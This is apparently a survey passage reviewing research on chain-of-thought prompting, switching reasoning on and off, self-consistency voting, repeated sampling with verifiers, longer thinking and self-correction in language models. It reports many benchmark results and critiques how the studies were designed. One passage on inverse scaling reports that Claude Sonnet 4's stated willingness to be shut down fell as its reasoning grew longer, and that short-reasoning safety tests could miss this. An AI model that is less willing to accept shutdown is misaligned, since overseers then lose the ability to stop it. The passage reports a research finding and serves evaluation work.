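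Even on a suitable task, a model may learn less from worked examples than it seems to. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) examined a classical planning problem and found that the gains quickly disappeared when the test problems were more general than the examples, although the same procedure would have solved both. Wei and colleagues had reported more encouraging results when they gave models examples that joined the last letters of two-word names, then tested them on names of three and four words. Accuracy fell as the names grew longer, but it stayed well above that of ordinary few-shot prompting, which failed. The planning result suggests that this kind of transfer is limited and that users may need examples that closely match their problem.

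### The instruction and the reasoning

*An automatically discovered chain-of-thought prompt generalizes to novel models and datasets* (2023) was an early test of existing step-by-step phrases on newer models. It used six question-answering datasets, including some on science and medicine, and reported that a phrase found by a program generalized to the new models and datasets.

Two years later, the instruction helped much less. In June 2025, the Wharton researchers who tested expert roles also published a report on chain-of-thought prompting. They used GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions, and ran 25 trials in each condition. For models without built-in reasoning, asking for step-by-step thinking produced a small average gain but made the answers more variable, which is a drawback when a model must answer the same question correctly every time. For reasoning models, the gain was negligible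 and responses took 20% to 80% longer. With only 198 questions, the study could not reliably detect a gain of a point or two.

Written reasoning may still help a model even if the instruction to think step by step no longer does. This distinction hardly mattered in 2022, because models seldom reasoned at length unless asked. A reasoning model does so with or without the instruction, so the Wharton comparison does not measure how well it would perform without reasoning. The same is true of Vaugrante and colleagues' null result for this prompt, since their plain prompts also allowed reasoning.

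GPT-4o, one of the models in that replication, already reasoned without being told to, so the instruction to think step by step had become redundant. But when Sprague and colleagues demanded an immediate answer, it scored 58.8% on GSM8K, compared with 95.8% when it reasoned. The instruction may therefore still be useful where something else in the prompt suppresses reasoning, such as a request to reply with a single letter.

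### Reasoning switched on and off

Many recent models have a setting that turns built-in reasoning on or off, so researchers can test the effect of written reasoning without changing the weights or the question. The comparisons published in 2026 mostly use open models and tasks other than mathematics. Their results are mixed, much as the 2024 results for such tasks would suggest.

*Task Complexity Matters* (2026) tested reasoning in sentiment analysis, where a model classifies the feeling a text expresses. Reasoning helped in 12 of 14 comparisons on GoEmotions, which has many fine-grained emotion categories. On simpler tasks, such as classifying product reviews, it lowered the score in 36% to 57% of comparisons. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) had models predict how individual people would answer survey questions. Reasoning changed accuracy by no more than 2 points, although the predictions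 correlated somewhat better with people's real answers. It also made each prediction 3 times slower for Ministral 3, 5 times for Gemma 4 and 21 times for Qwen 3.

In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's exact-match score from 96.1% to 97.6% on 2,417 examples, eliminating more than a third of its errors. The researchers still left reasoning off in their main experiments because they judged that the improvement did not justify the extra cost and delay.

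The value of comparing a model's scores with reasoning on and off depends on whether the "off" setting actually stops the reasoning. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested models on spelling tasks, such as counting the characters in a word. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasons by design, and its "off" setting only stopped the software from counting the reasoning separately. Its apparent gains are therefore weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. The tests of Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B are more informative because both models can turn reasoning off and had to return a single result in a fixed format, which left little room for reasoning in the answer. Gemma scored almost the same with either setting, but mostly on tasks where it was already close to the maximum.

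Training a model to work with reasoning on or off may also weaken it when reasoning is off. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found that, on simple questions with numerical answers, Qwen3 models with reasoning off did clearly worse than the previous generation, Qwen2.5, even when the Qwen3 models were of similar or larger size. If the training caused this, part of the gain from turning reasoning on only restores lost ability. A fairer baseline would include the best available model that was never trained to reason at length, though that model would differ in other ways too.

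Comparisons between separately trained versions have that problem. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following models, and the reasoning models were more accurate on 4 of 6 benchmarks. On two of these, which combine text and images, they made fewer logical errors. On others they made as many errors or more, but recovered from them more often. When the researchers detected no error, both kinds of model were right 96% to 99% of the time. This suggests that written reasoning can help by giving a model a chance to correct a mistake before it answers.

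### Tasks where written reasoning lowers accuracy

Written reasoning can also reduce accuracy. On SyntaxBench's palindrome task, the model must decide whether a string reads the same in both directions. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B was right 95.2% of the time with reasoning off and 88.6% with it on. The test used 800 strings, so a difference of this size is very unlikely to be chance. The result is surprising because checking a palindrome is a symbolic task that is easy to do step by step.

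Psychologists have long known that people do worse at some tasks when they think aloud, and models also do worse at some of these tasks when they reason in writing. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) lists three: judging whether a string fits an artificial grammar, recognising a face among similar ones, and learning a category from examples. In the grammar task, people see strings generated by hidden rules and then judge whether new strings follow the same rules. They can often do this without being able to state the rules, and trying to explain their reasoning makes them less accurate. Models may fail for a similar reason, by replacing a pattern they had picked up from the examples with an incorrect explicit rule, but the drop in accuracy alone does not show that the cause is the same.

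Reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct first answer. *BrainBench* (2026) tested commonsense questions designed to mislead. Extended reasoning helped when the right answer depended on what a speaker meant rather than on the literal words. It hurt on some questions about physics and about the scope of a phrase, where the model sometimes reasoned its way from a correct first answer to a wrong one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes a different failure on questions about what other people believe. Models often started from the answer options and then justified one of them. Making the model work out an answer before matching it to the options reduced the problem.

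Harm of this kind is less well established than the gains in mathematics. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* reports that ordinary models beat reasoning models, and suggests that the questions reward pattern recognition. That explanation would be more convincing if the researchers had classified the benchmark before seeing the scores. *OptimalThinkingBench* found little evidence that reasoning reduced the accuracy of Qwen3 models on simple questions, although reasoning did make them slower.

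Some of the apparent harm may also come from how answers are scored. In the tests by Sprague and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on CommonsenseQA from 74.9% to 68.5%. But the scoring program could not find an answer in 8.6% of the step-by-step responses, compared with 1.1% of the immediate ones, and this could account for most of the drop in score.

Turning on reasoning can also affect measurements other than accuracy. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models for implicit bias, such as associating a social group with a negative trait without saying so directly. Reasoning reduced the measured bias by up to 91% in some settings. The researchers had expected an effect because such tests may depend on the same kind of unspoken pattern learning as artificial grammars. A bias test run with reasoning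 off may therefore poorly predict how the same model behaves with it on, and vice versa.

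## Taking a vote over many answers, and thinking longer

A chain of thought can go wrong at any step, but another sample from the same model may avoid the mistake. Self-consistency therefore samples many chains and takes the most common final answer. A longer single chain instead gives the model more steps in which to detect an error before answering.

### The original vote

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, giving the model a few worked examples, but sampled 40 answers to each question at a temperature above zero. They ignored the reasoning and took the most common final answer. One of their problems describes a 60-mile bike trip with two stops, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and asks how far apart the stops are. At temperature 0, PaLM left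 out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, by different calculations. The method relies on correct chains reaching the same answer while incorrect chains reach different ones.

On GSM8K, PaLM 540B scored 56.5% with a single answer and 74.4% with the vote. The gain was 12.5 points on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, but only 1.7 on CommonsenseQA. The other models in the study, UL2, LaMDA and GPT-3, also improved on almost every benchmark. Most of the gain usually came from the first 5 or 10 samples.

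The vote used 40 times as many samples as its baseline, so the researchers also ran a fairer test on LaMDA. They shuffled the worked examples into 40 orders and took a vote over the model's most probable answer for each order. This raised the GSM8K score from 17.1% to 19.2%, whereas a vote over 40 randomly sampled chains reached 27.7%. Both votes used 40 answers, so the difference probably comes from the greater variety of the random samples.

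### When a vote helps and when it hurts

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability p. A vote over three independent samples is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has the probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.6 this is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, and at p = 0.4 it is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352. Voting amplifies whichever answer the model already gives most often, and the effect grows with the number of answers. The last column below shows an invented benchmark on which the model is right 85% of the time on half the questions and 40% on the other half.

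| Samples in the vote | Every question at 60% | Every question at 40% | Half at 85%, half at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| 9 | 73.3% | 26.7% | 63.0% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 15.4% | 57.7% |

On the mixed benchmark, accuracy rises and then falls as the number of samples grows. Voting over three samples is enough to fix most errors on the easy questions, and adding more mainly lowers accuracy on the hard ones. With unlimited samples, the score would fall to 50%.

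Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found the same rise and fall in GPT-3.5's accuracy. On AVeriTeC, one of their benchmarks, which has 500 claims to fact-check and four possible verdicts, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls grew from 2 to 1,000. To win the vote, a verdict needs more votes than any other, but not a majority. On one claim, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 67% of the time, so a large vote would be right. On another, it gave the right verdict 34% of the time and one wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a large vote would be wrong.

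The researchers also derived a formula for the best number of samples on a two-option benchmark with two levels of difficulty:

K* = 2 ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

Here α is the share of easy questions, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances of a right answer on easy and hard questions. For the mixed benchmark, the formula gives about 4, in line with the table. The accompanying theorem about when accuracy rises or falls has some conditions reversed, and would predict a steady rise for the same benchmark.

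Correlated errors also limit how much voting can help. If a model always gets the same 60% of questions right and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the others, a vote of any size scores 60%, the same as a single answer. Different models can share mistakes too. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026), a plain vote among several AI agents scored 68.1% on 5,000 MMLU questions. A method that allowed for dependence between the agents' answers scored 75.5%, after the researchers tuned one setting on questions with known answers. A version that needed no known answers gained 3.6 points. The best single agent, which the researchers also chose using known answers, was more accurate than any of these votes.

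### Larger votes and harder questions

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *More Agents Is All You Need*, tested votes over 40 samples on mathematics, general knowledge, chess positions and code. GPT-3.5 improved from 73% to 85% on GSM8K and from 59% to 70% on MMLU, but only from 51% to 55% on chess. Llama 2 13B rose from 35% to 59% on GSM8K, passing the 54% that Llama 2 70B scored with a single answer. However, computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so 40 answers from the smaller model took about 40 × 13 / 70 = 7.4 times as much computation as one of similar length from the larger. A later retest with up to 25 samples, *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025), again found gains in mathematics.

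On hard benchmarks, voting can hurt on more questions than it helps. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per question from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B on GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on other questions were larger.

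This is less alarming than it sounds, because a question can count as harmed even if the model never answered it reliably. For example, a question counts as harmed if voting reduces the model's chance of choosing the right option from 20% to zero. Models that score close to the 25% expected from guessing will have many such questions. A more practical problem is that agreement between samples did not show which answers to trust. Even where the samples agreed most, the winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

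### Finding the right answer among the samples

Voting discards a correct answer that appears only rarely. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct solution (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), but the vote will almost certainly choose a different answer. A verifier, meaning any reliable way to check a solution, could pick out the correct one.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured this gap with up to 10,000 samples per problem. They tried a vote, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) and a combination of the two. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on 128 problems from MATH:

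| Samples per problem | At least one sample is right | Best selection method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.50% |
| 10,000 | 98.44% | 41.41% |

The middle column depends on oracle labels, because checking whether any sample is correct requires knowing the true answer. Some correct answers could be lucky guesses, but the researchers read 105 reasoning chains that had reached the recorded answer on GSM8K and judged more than 90% of them valid.

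Repeated sampling is much more useful where software can check the answer. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs in software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Five attempts by DeepSeek fixed more than one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 29.6% against 26.7%, at about a fifth of the price. However, the same tests both identified the successful attempts and graded them, so a programmer would need equally good tests before knowing the fix to get similar results. Even the benchmark's tests gave inconsistent results on the same code for 11.3% of the problems.

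Chen and colleagues note that Google's result for Gemini Ultra on MMLU came from a vote over 32 samples, and that its programming system AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million programs per problem and then filtered them.

If no such check exists, another model can score the samples, but its mistakes matter more as the number of samples grows, because some wrong answer is then likely to get a very high score. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite several studies in which accuracy eventually fell for this reason. They also warn that model judges can favour longer answers or answers in a particular position.

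Open-ended answers are harder to vote on because two good essays or programs are rarely identical. One solution is to choose the sample that is most similar, on average, to all the others. If similarity means an exact match, this is an ordinary vote. Li and colleagues used the overlap in text between programs as their measure of similarity and raised GPT-3.5's score on HumanEval from 67% to 73%. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples, and 40 samples make 780 pairs. The choice also depends on whether the measure recognises equivalent answers.

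*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tested voting on a model browsing the web by sampling several possible next actions and carrying out the most common one. With ten samples, success on WebArena-Lite rose from 38.8% to 43.2%, but on Online-Mind2Web it fell from 22.6% with one sample to 15.1% with twenty. It probably fell because different wordings of the same good action split the vote.

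### Other strategies on the same budget

In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Junlin Wang and colleagues compared self-consistency with six more complicated strategies. Plan-and-Solve has the model plan first, Least-to-Most breaks the question into parts, and Progressive-Hint feeds earlier answers back as hints. Reflexion has the model criticise its attempts and try again. The other two were debate and Tree-of-Thoughts, in which the model rates partial solutions and continues the promising ones. Most comparisons used five datasets and a budget of 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question.

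Self-consistency usually matched or beat other methods given the same budget. The main exception among the five datasets was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Plan-and-Solve beat plain self-consistency on HotpotQA, but only when it also took a vote over several answers. Since both methods then take a vote, this result supports using a better prompt for each sample and isn't evidence against sampling.

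Tree-of-Thoughts was a clearer exception. On Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, it beat self-consistency by a wide margin with GPT-4, even allowing for cost. It did considerably worse with GPT-3.5. The method depends on the model recognising good partial solutions, and GPT-3.5 may not have done this well enough.

### Longer thinking by one model

Training a model to reason at length can improve accuracy far more than a vote does. The cleanest evidence comes from *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), which switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B without changing their weights. It tested the models on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and general knowledge, with eight samples per question. On average, the models got most of their samples wrong on 36.9% of the questions with reasoning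 off and 13.6% with it on. The study did not hold the number of tokens constant, so the gain includes the benefit of much longer answers.

Returns still diminish when a reasoning model is made to think for longer. *s1* (2025) controls how long a model reasons, for example by blocking the token that would end its reasoning and adding a word such as "Wait". Its model reached 57% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, using about 7,300 thinking tokens, but the gains eventually levelled off. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a similar rise, followed by repetitive text and falling accuracy. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that additional thinking did not reliably help on questions that depend mainly on knowledge.

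In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues found that correct solutions were often shorter than incorrect ones to the same question. Mistakes may cause the extra length rather than the reverse, because a model that makes an error may get stuck and write more.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which longer reasoning might worsen performance. In one, the prompt states that the reader has an apple and an orange, adds up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. To vary the length of reasoning, the researchers either requested a particular amount of thinking or let the model answer freely five times and ranked the answers by length.

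Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% under both methods. DeepSeek R1's fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only when the researchers ranked free answers by length. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, though it wrote shorter chains on this task. When the irrelevant material was Python code, o3 became more accurate as it was asked to think more, while Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%.

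A reader commenting on a post about *Inverse Scaling in Test Time Compute* objected that confusion could cause both long reasoning chains and wrong answers. That could plausibly explain the results when models chose how long to reason and their answers were ranked by length, and therefore R1's large drop. It does not explain Opus 4's drop in average accuracy when the researchers set the amount of thinking. But they also changed the prompt's wording, from "don't think" to "ultrathink", so length may not be the only cause.

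The harm also seems to be limited to particular tasks. Gema and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K and a version with irrelevant sentences added. On a task of predicting grades from misleading data, a few solved examples in the prompt removed most of the harm. The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed willingness to be turned off also fell with longer reasoning, from 60% to 47%. These were answers to a questionnaire, so they do not show how the model would act, but a safety test that uses only short reasoning could miss the change.

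### Voting with current reasoning models

Voting still helps reasoning models, but usually by fewer points because they make fewer mistakes to begin with. Althoubi compared four reasoning models with four that answered without extended reasoning on MATH-500. The models ranged from 7 to 32 billion parameters. These are the results of a vote over eight samples:

| Models | Accuracy of one sample | Average gain from voting | Share of errors removed |
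|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 94.8% to 96.4% | 1.1 points | 25% |
| Without extended reasoning | 84.4% to 90.2% | 3.5 points | 25% |

On the other four benchmarks, which left more room for improvement, voting removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the other models' errors. The gains are worthwhile if mistakes have serious consequences, but they require eight times as many samples, and each sample is already a long chain of reasoning.

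Reasoning also makes the remaining errors harder to outvote. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match, for both Qwen3 models and on all five benchmarks. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, the probability rose from 30% to 49%. The pattern also held on questions where both settings made mistakes, in all nine comparisons that had enough of them, so the increase could be only partly due to the reasoning models failing on different, harder questions.

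Althoubi tested seven methods of giving more weight to confident answers on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote in 98.5% of cases, so it could rarely do better.

Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, is more pessimistic about whether the extra computation is worthwhile. With 20 samples, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite used about 20 times the tokens and gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA, or one question out of 250. With 15 samples, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500. That would eliminate four out of five errors, but the estimate is very uncertain because so few errors remained. Loo also had another model choose the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so the result is not an exact test of self-consistency.

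Other recent studies also found small or negative returns from voting on GPQA. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), a vote over three samples lowered accuracy by 2.5 points at roughly triple the cost. *EMS* (2026), which describes a method that stops voting once there is a clear winner, reports that increasing the pool from 9 to 13 voters added 1.5 points and used 29.9% more tokens. None of these tests gave a single reasoning chain as many tokens as the vote, so they do not show which uses a fixed budget better.

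## Asking a model to correct its own answers

Self-correction uses the extra calls in sequence, whereas the samples in a vote never influence one another. The user puts the model's answer back into the prompt and asks for a better one. This depends on mistakes being easier to recognise than to avoid, so that a model that solves a problem wrongly may still spot the error on a second reading.

### Two loops from 2023

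*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses a single model to write an answer, give feedback on it, and revise the answer using that feedback. The feedback and revision steps repeat up to four times, and each new prompt includes the earlier drafts and feedback. In one example, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The model's feedback is that the loop is slow and that a formula exists, and its next draft returns n(n + 1)/2.

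Madaan and colleagues found that scores rose by about 20 points on average when models refined their own answers, across seven tasks and three models (GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4). Some of these points are not comparable with points of accuracy. In the dialogue task, judges chose between GPT-4's first reply and its refined one, and the refined reply won by 74.6% to 25.4%. The paper counts this difference as a gain of 49.2 points, although the refined reply's share was 24.6 points above an even split.

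In mathematics, the gains from self-correction were 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT responded that everything looked good for 94% of the problems, although about 25% of its answers were wrong, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of its wrong answers. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gains exceeded 5 points.

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built such a signal into the loop. After each attempt, an evaluator judges whether the model succeeded. If it failed, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and starts again with up to three of its latest reflections in the prompt. The evaluator differed between tasks:

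- In AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, simple rules flagged an attempt as a failure if the model kept repeating an action or took more than 30 actions. Over 12 rounds the model completed 130 of 134 tasks, and Shinn and colleagues report a gain of 22 points over the same agent retrying without reflections.
- In programming, the model wrote up to six tests for its own code. GPT-4's score on HumanEval rose from 80.1% to 91.0%.
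- On 100 questions from HotpotQA, a program compared each answer with the true one and allowed a retry only if they differed. GPT-4 with access to Wikipedia improved from 39% to 51%.

### How an oracle label inflates a result

The HotpotQA experiment uses an oracle label, meaning the correct answer, which would not be available in real use. The program doesn't show the label to the model and uses it only to decide when to stop. Because it stops as soon as the model answers correctly, the model can't change a right answer to a wrong one, which is the main risk of revision. Further attempts can therefore raise the score but never lower it.

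Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ran this kind of loop with and without the labels. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and then answered again with the review in the prompt, for up to two rounds. These are the accuracies:

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised, with oracle labels | Revised twice, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
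| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

When oracle labels show which answers are wrong, even random guessing would look like self-correction. CommonsenseQA questions have five options. If a program kept GPT-3.5's right answers and replaced each wrong one with a random choice from the untried options, it would correct half of the wrong answers within two guesses, raising accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-3.5's own reviews raised it to 89.7%, less than 2 points higher.

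Without the labels, accuracy fell in every row. GPT-3.5's large drop on CommonsenseQA was probably due partly to the review prompt, which instructed the model to find problems with its answer and so implied that there were some. Huang and colleagues therefore tried three more neutral prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 70B. After two rounds on GSM8K, Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5%, depending on the prompt. GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 90.0% or 91.0%, a difference of three questions or one in a sample of 200. The evidence that revision failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms the better models.

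### Weak first prompts and fair tests

Part of Self-Refine's gain came from giving the model clearer instructions after the first draft. One of its tasks was to write a text that used all of 20 to 30 given words, but the prompt for the first draft did not make clear that every word had to appear. The feedback prompt then included an instruction to look for missing words.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5. With the original prompts, revision raised coverage of the words from 53.0% to 61.1% but used seven calls instead of one. When they told the model at the start to include all the words, a single call reached 81.8%. Applying the Self-Refine loop to these better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

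Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the field for faults like these. They argue that researchers had merged three questions that need different experiments: whether a model can improve its best first answer unaided, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final answer is better than other methods would produce.

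None of these experiments may use oracle labels. To show that a model can improve its best answer, researchers must write the first prompt as carefully as the revision prompt and let the first attempt use any tools or training that could improve it. If a system searches the web only while revising, for example, the improvement may come only from the search. To show that self-correction beats other methods, researchers must compare it with a strong baseline that uses similar compute, such as self-consistency. Kamoi and colleagues also recommend measuring directly how often the feedback identifies an error. They say a study that reports failure should have used good revision prompts.

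By these criteria, they found no convincing case in work up to May 2024 of a model improving its answers on general tasks through prompting alone. The exceptions were tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For instance, a model asked to list politicians born in New York can check each name with a separate question.

### Recovery and harm rates

Revision can make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy follows from these rates and the accuracy of the first answers:

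change = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate

If revision corrects 35% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 15 points (0.5 × 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.15). A model that starts at 90% loses 1 point (0.1 × 0.35 − 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.01). Both models revise equally well, but the second has few errors left to correct and many right answers to spoil. Revision breaks even when the starting accuracy equals the correction rate divided by the sum of the two rates, here 0.35 / 0.40, or 87.5%.

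These rates are realistic. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), which sets out the identity, reports a recovery rate of 35.0% and a harm rate of 5.4% for Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The model corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 correct answers to wrong ones, lowering its accuracy by 1.1 points from 89.3%.

Oracle labels set the harm rate to zero, leaving only the positive term. The identity also suggests that self-correction will become less useful as models improve, unless their harm rates fall too.

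### A 2026 test on 29 open models

Zhang tested 29 open models on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. The models revised once, with no outside information. Most of the changes were small:

| Benchmark | Models tested | Models that lost accuracy | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 28 | 20 | −0.6 points |
| GSM8K | 28 | 10 | +0.1 points |
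| Corr2Cause | 26 | 9 | +0.1 points |

Zhang's largest gain on GSM8K was 25.5 points, for Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. In tests by Sprague and colleagues, the same model scored close to 17.4% when it answered immediately and 85.4% when it reasoned step by step. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) also tested the model on GSM8K in *More Yap Less Meaning*, and they report that their models' first-answer scores agreed with the developers' figures where those existed. Zhang's first prompt therefore seems to have left the model little chance to reason.

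The second answers were better than the first, but this gain is little evidence of whether a model can correct its best work. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. At the same rates, a starting accuracy of 85.4% would have fallen by about 11 points. This is only an illustration, because the rates would probably differ if the first answers were better.

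Other models besides Llama 3.1 8B also started poorly. On GSM8K, 18 of the 28 models scored below 50% on their first answers, including Qwen2.5 72B at 40.9% and Gemma 3 27B at 21.2%. By comparison, GPT-3.5 scored 75.9% in 2023. The GSM8K results as a whole are therefore a poor guide to how revision works after a properly prompted first attempt.

Some results on Corr2Cause also look like effects of the setup. Three different models had the same initial accuracy, 84.77%, which suggests that they gave the same answer to every question, probably "no". The revision prompt included an instruction to correct an answer that the premises did not justify, which may have pushed other models toward that answer too. That could explain much of the largest gain on this task, a rise from 56.1% to 83.7% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. On BoolQ, Devstral 2 fell from 91.4% to 30.5%. Random guessing would get about half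 of those questions right, so the model may often have failed to give a readable answer, which Zhang counts as wrong.

Results that show no change can be just as misleading. OLMo 3 7B scored 40.4% on GSM8K before and after revision, and no answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The program kept the first answer unless the model explicitly asked for a change, and in 432 cases it did so because the model gave no clear decision.

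Zhang's comparison of prompts is more informative because it held the first answers fixed. Eleven models revised the same BoolQ answers under five instructions, which ranged from strongly urging them to keep an answer to strongly urging them to change it. All five instructions lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it the least. The more forceful requests to change an answer turned more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse.

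A system could also revise only the answers that seem likely to benefit. Zhang trained small classifiers to choose these answers using features of the first response, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5 7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but selective revision raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy by 27.6 points, but selective revision eliminated that gain. Zhang calls the classifier results exploratory because it is unclear from the surviving records whether every classifier was tested on questions it had not been trained on.

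### Puzzles with checkable answers

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks on which revision should work. Their clearest case is the satisfiability puzzle, in which the model has to set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. A clause might require that x₁ is true or x₂ is false. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one is easy because the model can go through the clauses one at a time and see whether each holds.

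| Model | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% |

The models rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one on the puzzles. This happened on at most 2.1% of all the puzzles for any model, compared with up to 13.25% on the other question sets.

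Gains were smaller elsewhere, especially for the strongest model. On the open-ended questions of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 35.3% to 47.0%, but Gemini 3 Pro rose only from 80.9% to 82.3%. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of 1.3 percentage points.

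Within BIG-Bench Extra Hard, tasks with easily checked answers tended to have larger average gains (a rank correlation of 0.65). Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easily a solver could check answers to each of the 23 tasks. Logic-grid puzzles gained 16.2 points, while film recommendations lost 4.3. The relationship is loose, though, because the logic-grid puzzles had a fairly low rating for ease of checking. They had the highest rating for the amount of reasoning required, and tasks rated higher on that measure also tended to gain more.

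When no answer is clearly right or wrong, a model may change its answer just because it is prompted to reconsider. In Codenames, a game in which a player gives a partner one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

Two features of the study limit what the satisfiability result proves. First, the revision prompt told the model to check every clause in turn, but the initial prompt did not. By Kamoi and colleagues' standard, a fairer baseline would be a single prompt that asks for the same check before the final answer. Second, Stav and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0 and did not compare revision with self-consistency or any other use of the same compute. An ordinary vote would work poorly on these puzzles because one formula can have many solutions, but a model could write several candidate solutions and choose one that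 passes the check. The study did not test whether revision would beat this method.

### Why outside feedback changes the outcome

Finding a mistake and fixing it are separate skills. Tyen and colleagues, in 2024 work cited by Zhang, found that models could correct a reasoning error when shown where it was, but could not find it themselves. Kamoi and colleagues similarly conclude from their survey that models can use reliable feedback but struggle to produce it.

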